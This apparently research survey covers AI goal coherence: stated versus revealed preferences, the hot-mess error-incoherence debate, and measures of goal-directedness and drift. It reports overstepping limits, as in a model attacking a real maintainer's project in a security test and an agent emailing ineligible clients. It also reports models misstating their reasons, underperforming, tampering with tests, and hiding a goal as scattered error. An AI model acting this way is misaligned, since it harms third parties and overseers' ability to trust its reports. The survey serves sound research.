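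Wang and colleagues object that the trolley scenario is as hypothetical as the general question, because the model has no reason to think that anyone is on the track. They therefore had their 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a job more often when it was dull, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, than when it was creative. All 20 also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even though they otherwise favoured questions where they could help most. A developer who only asked a model whether it values honesty would probably not discover this avoidance.

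The apparent size of the gap depends partly on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares models' stated values with their choices in scenarios, with and without a neutral option. When models could decline to rank values they barely distinguished, their remaining stated preferences agreed much better with their forced choices in the scenarios. When they could also answer "depends" in the scenarios, many did so almost every time, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. A low correlation in such a test may therefore reflect a model that commits to very little rather than one that acts against its principles.

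*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 versions of open-weight models in four steps. It used the same 5,144 situations throughout, so differences between steps could not come from different situations. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, wrote its own answer, and then chose between that answer and the ready-made ones. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons, and the answer GLM-4.7 wrote was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

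Across situations, the ratings predicted the choices moderately well. Only 17 versions gave enough usable answers to check. The median version chose the higher-rated response about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. All 17 did better than chance in each of the four collections of situations, and ten met every condition the researchers had set in advance.

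Chetvergov and colleagues also summarised each version's ratings, choices and free answers as rankings of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The median correlation was 0.73 between the rankings from ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between those from ratings and free answers. The lower figure is weak evidence that models express different values in their writing than the ones they endorse, because another program had to infer the values in each free answer from its text, and the main program used for this found none in nearly half the answers. No version met the researchers' own standard for a firm conclusion here.

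The last step gave a much clearer result. All 17 versions that met the conditions for this test preferred their own earlier answer to the ready-made ones. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the ready-made answer) to 1 (always choosing their own), the median was 0.79. Choices that changed with the order of the options counted as zero. So there is a good deal of continuity between what a model writes and what it later picks. Shared values would explain this, but so would a preference for familiar phrasing. A fluent answer written for the occasion may also be better than a ready-made one, which would have the same effect.

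### Choosing well and explaining badly

A system can also weigh its options consistently but be wrong about how it weighs them. Freedman and Toni studied this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), using choices like the one between the cheap ticket and the fast one. Four models, each with and without reasoning, chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes. For the drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep to the treatment. Neither option was better on all four. The model had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most.

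Freedman and Toni then looked for the weights that best explained 400 of these problems. If p is the probability that the model chooses option A, their formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

where each d is A's lead over B on one attribute, in steps, each b is the weight of that attribute, and b₀ allows for a general leaning towards A or B. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8, and there is no general leaning. If drug A is one step better on efficacy, one step worse on safety and otherwise equal, the sum is 0.4 and the model should choose A about 60 per cent of the time. The attribute that did most to favour A is efficacy, so an honest and well-informed chooser of A should name efficacy.

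The fitted weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices on 100 new problems for each subject. The models therefore traded off the attributes at fairly steady rates, as coherence requires within a single kind of choice. Freedman and Toni fitted the weights separately for each subject, so their results do not show whether a model that gives safety the most weight when choosing between drugs also does so when choosing between policies.

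The attribute that a model named matched the one with the largest calculated effect only 61.0 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement came from cases where two attributes mattered almost equally and either would have been a fair answer. In the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was clearest, the match rose to 89 per cent. The models also weren't naming attributes at random, since they almost never gave the thickness of the border on the drug's label as their reason when it was one of the four attributes.

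Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the formula and the model disagreed about the reason for the model's choice, and deleted one attribute at a time. Deleting the attribute that the formula picked out changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, while deleting the one that the model named changed it in 36 per cent. The formula was the better guide to what affected the choice, though the model's stated reason still carried some information.

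An agent can misreport its reasons and still have coherent goals. The travel assistant could value every hour at $27 and still claim that it picks trains for their comfort. An observer would then predict its purchases much better from its past purchases than from its explanations. If the weights had shifted from problem to problem, no formula of this kind would have worked.

### An attack that the model called harmful

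In the drug problems, a wrong explanation had no consequences. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares what the model said about such an attack with what it did.

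They returned to the point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model carry on, in a simulation that could harm nobody, or asked it directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed. When asked, the model was already more likely than not, with about four additions, to reply that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions.

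Writing for an audience cannot explain this gap, because the model had no character to play or reader to please. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long and difficult tasks. They did not test this, which would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. The model may have given harm less weight once it was working towards a result, which would be a difference in goals between the two contexts. Or it may have given harm the same weight but reached a different conclusion about the maintainer during the task than when asked directly, which would be a difference in beliefs. The observed attack rate is consistent with both.

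## Whether a model's errors repeat or scatter

In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Claude Mythos 5 attacked the software project in every run. Many language model failures are less regular, appearing in one run but not the next even when the question is the same. A failure that recurs could come from a wrong goal, while one that comes and goes looks more like an accident. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of models' error is of each kind, and whether the balance shifts as models become more capable and take on longer tasks.

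### The hot mess conjecture

The study grew out of a blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. A common fear about advanced AI is that it will pursue a slightly wrong goal with superhuman skill. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this fear depends on a very intelligent machine also being very coherent. People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. He conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory.

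To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities between them: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then sorted the whole list by intelligence. Six others sorted it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function or a consistent set of goals could explain what each entity does. Nobody sorted by both, and he did not tell them the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held within each of three groups: living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

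The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation for its result, that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because people understand fewer of the crow's actions. He also noted that an agent could become less coherent and still get better at achieving its goals, if its abilities grew fast enough. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argues that the danger from a system depends on how much influence it has over its environment, and that coherence is the wrong thing to ask about.

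### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers spread around that average. For each question,

error = bias² + variance

and over a set of questions,

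error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same errors on every run, and a score of 1 means that all of its error comes from variation between runs. Statisticians usually split error this way across several retrainings of a model, but here the same trained model is run several times.

Suppose a question has four options and the first is correct. The right answer is then (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model that picks the second option gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error of that wrong answer is 1² + 1² = 2. Now suppose the model answers correctly except in a share p of runs, when it always makes this same mistake. Its average answer is (1 − p, p, 0, 0), so

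- error = 2p
- bias² = p² + p² = 2p²
- variance = 2p − 2p² = 2p(1 − p)
- error-incoherence = 2p(1 − p) / 2p = 1 − p

A model that fails in 10 per cent of runs therefore scores 0.9, even though all its failures are identical. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the score would be 1 − 2p/3:

| Share of runs that fail | Score if the mistake is always the same | Score if mistakes are spread evenly |
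|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When failures are rare, the error-incoherence score depends mostly on how rare they are and hardly at all on whether they resemble one another. Suppose an office tells the travel assistant to buy the cheapest ticket, but in one run out of ten it buys a more expensive one from a particular railway company to increase that company's sales. The assistant's error-incoherence is 0.9, even though every failure serves the same goal.

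### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, the target was a program that passed every test, and a run's error depended on which tests its program failed. For the main multiple-choice results, they measured error with logarithms of probabilities instead of squares, but the trends were similar either way.

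Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took. On every kind of task, errors were more scattered when the reasoning or the series of actions was longer. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every run, though they chose this example because it was among the most variable. In their later summary, they call the link between length and scattered errors their most robust finding.

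Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the runs on each GPQA question and each software task into a longer half and a shorter half. Errors in the longer half were clearly more scattered, while accuracy was about the same.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the questions could still be responsible for the scatter. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Errors would then scatter more in longer runs, whichever model produced them. The objection weakens any conclusion about what happens inside the models, but someone deciding how far to trust a long run still has reason to expect less predictable errors.

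Scattered errors in long tasks could also have several causes. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a model may lose track of a much earlier instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. Only the last is a fault in its goals. To test for the first, the post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the failure disappears, the model had the right goal but had lost track of the instruction. The post predicts that this explains most of the scatter, but reports no experiment.

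When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, the setting that controls how much a model may reason, accuracy rose and errors became slightly less scattered for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to go back and correct itself. By contrast, errors are more scattered in runs that go on longer than usual under the same budget, which may be because the model has run into difficulty.

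Averaging several answers helps more. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. For the model that makes the same mistake in 10 per cent of runs, squared bias is 0.02 and variance is 0.18. Averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 0.02, so error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Averaging is little use to an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email, because it cannot undo the action and try again.

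### Model size

To see whether larger models' errors scatter more, Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As size increased, the share of error that came from variation between runs fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

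Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew exactly what the model should be aiming for. They trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to imitate an optimiser, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The function was four-dimensional and much steeper in some directions than in others. The transformers trained on 20,000 recorded descents, learning to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position. Each then made 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The largest, with about 5 million parameters, had far less bias than the smallest, with about 47,000, but variance fell much more slowly with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

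RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replies that the smallest transformers had no wrong goal. They lost the path and stalled because they lacked the ability to follow it, so the fall in bias shows nothing about models that aim at the wrong thing. The variance also differs in kind from that in the other experiments. These transformers always gave their most likely output, so the same starting point always led to the same end, and all the spread came from different starting points. A transformer that reliably stopped a little short of the bottom, from whichever side it approached, could count as scattered.

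RobertM also thinks the paper makes too much of a few rising trends, since in most comparisons larger models' errors were as scattered as smaller models' errors or less so. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, because scatter clearly rises in both the survey and the experiment where transformers imitate an optimiser. He claimed only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less scattered. But the survey measured opinions, and the transformers' variance came from their starting points, so neither adds much to the mixed results from real language models.

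The measure itself may have produced some of the rise. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, scored some invented answers with the study's own code. In the logarithmic version, when a model answers with a single letter, almost all the error on any question that it usually gets right counts as variance:

| Nine answers to a question with three options | Error-incoherence |
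|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight with the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |

A model that is nearly always right scores higher than one that answers at random. Questions that a model gets wrong in the same way every time add bias to the total. A better model has fewer such questions, so its score can rise even if it changes its answers less often.

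Graham and colleagues then returned to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions and found, as the study had, that error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. They also tried four better-known measures, such as how often two runs disagree and how often a model wrongly answers a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families, and the same was true on GPQA. Larger models therefore gave more consistent answers, even though variation between runs accounted for a greater share of their remaining errors.

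### Rare failures and hidden goals

Hägele and colleagues suggest that the failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. RobertM objects that this relies on two meanings of "incoherent". A model with very low variance and even lower bias would score close to 1 on their measure of incoherence, even though it almost always did what it was trying to do and could pursue a goal very effectively. A co-author accepted that the word had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

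Sohl-Dickstein defended the link with goals by arguing that a scheming model, one that conceals a goal its developers did not intend, would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome, so its failures should appear as bias. That is true if the model acts on the goal every time it meets a particular question. If it does so in only one run in ten, most of the resulting error counts as variance, as with the travel assistant and the railway company. This could happen even if the model were following a strict rule. In the GPQA and MMLU tests, the worked examples before each question changed between runs. If something in those examples prompted the model to act on its hidden goal, the resulting errors would count as variance.

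A repeated error is not good evidence of a wrong goal either. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on images where they had to follow paths and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for this to be coincidence. Presumably the models misread the image in the same way each time, rather than having a goal of reporting the wrong colours.

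Error-incoherence also does not detect shifts in values between tasks. A model that always favoured one country in essays and another in vlogs would give the same answer in every run of each task. If one of those answers counted as wrong, the errors would be pure bias and the score would be 0, even though the model's preference changed with the task.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, so it is of little use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. On the open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied, because they couldn't calculate bias without a correct answer. They also warn about mis-specified rewards, where training encourages something other than what the developers wanted. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests might learn to tamper with the tests. As it gets better at earning the reward,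 the gap between the reward and what the developers wanted could come to account for nearly all of its remaining error. Hägele and colleagues thought their own tasks were largely free of this problem, so their results can't show how often it occurs. They argue that it deserves relatively more attention from researchers.

### Consistency in newer models

The models in the study date from the summer of 2025 or earlier and are now several generations old. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some much newer, including Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or a clearly desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, to rule out ambiguity or a lack of preference as the reason for differing answers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into positions that no single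 agent could sincerely hold together.

The models kept to one position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues added irrelevant cues, such as a threat or the offer of a tip, to 20 factual questions. Each of the 16 models kept to one position on at least 17 of the 20, even when the researchers pooled its answers across the versions of a question.

Models further trained on one narrow habit were much less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 who it was, it described itself in compatible ways all 20 times. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?" Researchers use models like these as stand-ins for AI with bad goals, but a model that confuses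 itself with the user is a poor guide to how an agent with a stable bad goal would behave.

These results are compatible with the finding about long reasoning, because the questions were short, reasoning was off for most of the models that offer it, and no model had to carry out a task. Graham and colleagues also chose questions on which they thought a model ought to be consistent, and they acknowledge that these overlap with what developers train models to get right. Their test is good at detecting blatant contradictions, but a model that passes it may still be inconsistent in other ways.

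Agents carrying out longer tasks are less dependable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes an agent based on a Claude Sonnet model that attempted 87 tasks five times each. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that it succeeded at least once on 24 of them but every time on only 12. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents and found that two years of gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. One part of their reliability score is consistency of outcome. If an agent succeeds in a share q of its runs on a task, it scores

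(2q − 1)²

which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails in 10 per cent of runs scores 0.64, and so does one that fails in 90 per cent, whereas error-incoherence would be 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other if the mistake were always the same. The consistency score does not depend on what the agent did when it failed. A researcher looking for a hidden goal would have to compare the failed runs themselves and check whether they led to the same outcome.

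## Testing whether an AI agent pursues the goal it was given

Suppose an office tells the travel assistant to buy the cheapest ticket, and it pays $45 when there was one for $40. Perhaps it is not trying to save money, or perhaps it is but missed the cheaper ticket. Error-incoherence measures whether the mistake repeats from run to run, but this would not help much to tell the two causes apart, because either could produce a mistake that repeats or one that doesn't. A longer record of purchases would not be enough either, since any goal fits any behaviour if the observer can assume anything about how the agent plans. Researchers have to add an assumption about how agents make mistakes, or find evidence other than purchases.

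### Predicting behaviour better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better than chance a utility function predicts a system's behavior.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. To get a prediction from the goal of reaching the cheese, they assume that the mouse chooses action a with probability

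P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b))

where u(a) is the expected utility of a, the sum covers every available action b, and β is how reliably the mouse picks the better action. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the best action. Of all the ways to achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random (it has the highest entropy), so it adds the fewest other assumptions about the mouse. The observer uses whichever β predicts the mouse best and calculates

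goal-directedness = average of [log P(action taken) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of actions available. For a task with several decisions, the observer adds up the amounts.

If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is also 80 per cent. The average logarithm is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. For a coin toss it is −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. The same calculation gives scores for other mice:

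| Mouse | Moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always turns right | 50% | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

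Because β can take any value, an agent can score above zero without being good at reaching its goal. But the measure cannot distinguish weak ability from weak interest. A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that is not very hungry would both score 0.19 if they reached the cheese equally often. The measure also allows only for random mistakes, so a mouse that wants the cheese but has never learned to turn left scores 0. An assistant that wants low prices but only looks at the first ticket on the list might also score 0.

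Easy goals lower the score too. MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent that always took the best route in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the target area, the agent's score for reaching the target fell, because more ways of moving would have done well by accident. The score is therefore better understood as a measure of the evidence that a system has a goal than of how strongly the system is committed to it.

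An observer who doesn't know the goal can try many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. If these include utility functions over the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance which outcomes the utility can depend on, but they may leave out the one that matters to the agent. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) instead propose measuring how much more likely the agent's behaviour would be if it were derived from a randomly chosen goal than if the behaviour itself were chosen at random.

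### Comparing results with abilities

A more direct way to separate ability from effort is to measure ability on its own. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models a task, tested them separately on the skills it required, and calculated

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result that its abilities would allow − random result)

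A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent per measurement. With five blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose that when a model is asked only to estimate heights, its estimates are good enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but the towers it actually builds average 16.5 cm. Its score is its improvement over random choice divided by the improvement its estimates allow, which is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Dividing by the best possible improvement instead would give 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6, but that would count errors the model could not avoid as a lack of interest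 in the task.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all now several generations old, on this task and three others with blocks. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but it still performed well below its abilities.

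This measure is fairer to a bounded agent than the first, because a model that measures badly has a lower target. But it assumes that an agent that can do each part of a task can also do the whole. Someone who can do each step of a calculation may still lose her place when she has to do all the steps in a row. Everitt and colleagues checked that the length of the text did not explain the decline, and read the logs to confirm that models nearly always had the right overall approach. But in three of the four tasks, they had to remind the models that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best.

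A low score could also come from a second goal. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. If so, a model that stops measuring early is trading precision for speed, like the travel assistant that pays more to save an hour. It could make this trade at the same rate every time and still score below 1, because the measure counts only the goal in the instructions.

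### Looking inside a model in a maze

An agent that takes a wrong turn may be pursuing the right goal with a mistaken idea of its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by comparing a model's moves with both the best route and the model's internal states. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open rooms to narrow corridors with a single route.

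In open rooms, all the model's moves were on a shortest route, but in the densest mazes only 67 per cent were. Arghal and colleagues then mirrored the mazes, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a maze harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on performance. So the model's errors depended on the difficulty of the maze, as one would expect of an agent that was trying to reach the goal but had limited ability.

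Arghal and colleagues also added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. In a third maze with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4 per cent of runs against 75.5). They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games.

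To find out what the model "believed" about a maze, they trained probes, small programs for reading a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square. Its accuracy was about 75 per cent just before the model began to reason and 60 per cent afterwards. Before the reasoning, it usually placed the model and the goal within a couple of squares of their true positions, but it located walls less precisely. Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 42 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for a guess. For sequences of five moves or more, it was more accurate before the reasoning. As the model reasons, its internal states seem to shift from representing the layout of the maze towards representing the next move.

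Behaviour and internal states largely agreed. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were right on the map that the probe had read from its internal states. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58 per cent were right on that map, and Arghal and colleagues attribute these to an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a missing goal. But some of this agreement must be due to chance. In an open room, two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so many wrong moves would look right even on a map with random errors.

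However, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than they fitted the decoded map in almost every condition, so the model must have used information that the probe missed. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions makes more moves count as right, whatever the model believes. They also tried to change the model's choices by replacing parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the start or the goal had moved. This worked only when they changed every layer of the network at once, at the text of the map or immediately before the answer. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The probe may therefore have read a trace of the model's beliefs that has little effect on its decisions.

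The method suits bounded agents better than a comparison with the ideal route does, because it judges an agent by what it seems to know. So far it has worked only where the agent can see everything. When Arghal and colleagues hid the parts of the maze the model had not yet reached, it walked back and forth and entered known dead ends. The larger GPT-5.1 Thinking did the same. The researchers could not tell whether the fault was in the models' abilities or in their pursuit of the goal, and left these mazes out of the main study.

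### Pressure towards another goal

An agent may start with the right goal and later stop pursuing it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Over the next 30 trading quarters, the model received emails and news articles in favour of a different goal, such as profit, though none ordered it to switch.

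The drift score compares an agent's behaviour under pressure with its own behaviour without pressure. If a model puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A model that is bad at choosing shares has a low baseline, so the score partly allows for limited ability.

All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the model's "one and only goal". Some of the drift under the weaker instructions may have been a reasonable reading of them, since a fund manager can listen to worried stakeholders without abandoning her goal.

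In a harder version, the model first had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right shares after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted 64 quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16. Models were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones. When Arike and colleagues combined the switch with outside pressure and asked the models at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal or a mixture of the two, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This suggests that GPT-4o mini had lost the goal and not just the ability to pursue it.

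The length of the text explained little of the drift. When the researchers replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with repeated nonsense, the drift returned, as if the model were copying whatever it had done before. They call this evidence only suggestive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports something similar for a simulated vending-machine business, where models made a profit in most runs but sometimes broke down completely, with no clear link to how full their memory was.

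*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters under the original pressure. But when these models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. In the version with a temporary goal, most identified the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but kept the shares the fund already held. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all these tests. In one test, clearer instructions about what to do with existing shares were enough to fix GPT-5-mini's behaviour, so part of the apparent drift was uncertainty about the task.

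Drift can also reveal a goal that the model already had. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, told coding agents to favour one value over another while comments in the code argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini almost never broke an instruction to make user records anonymous. When the instruction was to leave the records as they were and the comments argued for privacy, it went from no violations to nearly constant ones. An agent would behave this way if it ranked privacy above this kind of instruction and was more likely to act on that ranking when reminded. It would score badly for pursuing the goal it was given, although its own priorities had not changed.

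### Unclear instructions and long projects

Before attributing an agent's failure to its goals, a researcher has to rule out bad data, careless execution and missing instructions. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, did this with an agent based on a DeepSeek model that sent updates to clients of a fictional Hong Kong investment firm. Only 14 of the 415 people in the firm's records were eligible, and a manager kept asking the agent to reach more. In an easier version without pressure, the agent still wrote to a few ineligible people because the firm's records contradicted each other. It also sometimes showed clients one another's addresses. Voroshilov counted neither error as drift.

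After six messages from the manager, the agent wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions listed the eligibility conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they described its job only as helping with client communications. The second figure is hardly evidence that the agent lost its goal, because nobody had told it about the conditions. Even with the conditions in its instructions, the agent searched for ineligible people in every run. Voroshilov treats this as an early stage of drift, but the agent may only have been checking who was in the database.

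The agent relaxed different conditions for different records. In one set, it ignored investor status, which raised the number of recipients from 14 to 94, and still required consent, although ignoring consent would have raised the number to 140. In another set, ignoring investor status would have added only 11 people, and the agent ignored consent instead. Voroshilov concludes that the legal importance of a condition played no part. But an agent would make the same choices if it gave consent some weight and ignored it only when ignoring investor status added too few people. So would an agent that, like Simon's house seller, accepted the first list that seemed long enough.

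The most recent agents keep to a goal for hours when nobody tries to divert them. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked four agents, based on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, to build 3D computer games from scratch. A typical game took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours. The best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as specified. The logs suggest that the agents fell short mostly because they lacked the ability, since they rarely lost track of the goal.

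How well the agents pursued their goal depends on what counts as the goal. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 tied on those tests, but when people played the games without knowing which agent had made them, Astra's expected win rate was more than twice Kimi's. An agent also has to change its plans during a long project, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that such changes can be hard to distinguish from goal drift. It describes existing measures of goal persistence as early and non-standardised.

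### One context at a time

Most of these tests would not detect an agent whose goals differed between contexts, because they set a goal and score the agent against it within one kind of task. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of their tasks, which suggests that a model's effort is fairly stable, but every task involved blocks and came with its own goal. The rotated mazes looked different but had the same goal. Drift experiments do compare an agent with itself under different conditions, though usually within one simulation.

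Menon and colleagues repeated their tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering withstood direct pressure in the fund but drifted in the emergency room. When it took over from GPT-4o mini, it struggled in the fund but recovered in the emergency room. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choices in the emergency room, a difference in the length of the runs or the model's own values could explain such results. Resistance to drift in one setting is therefore weak evidence of resistance in another.

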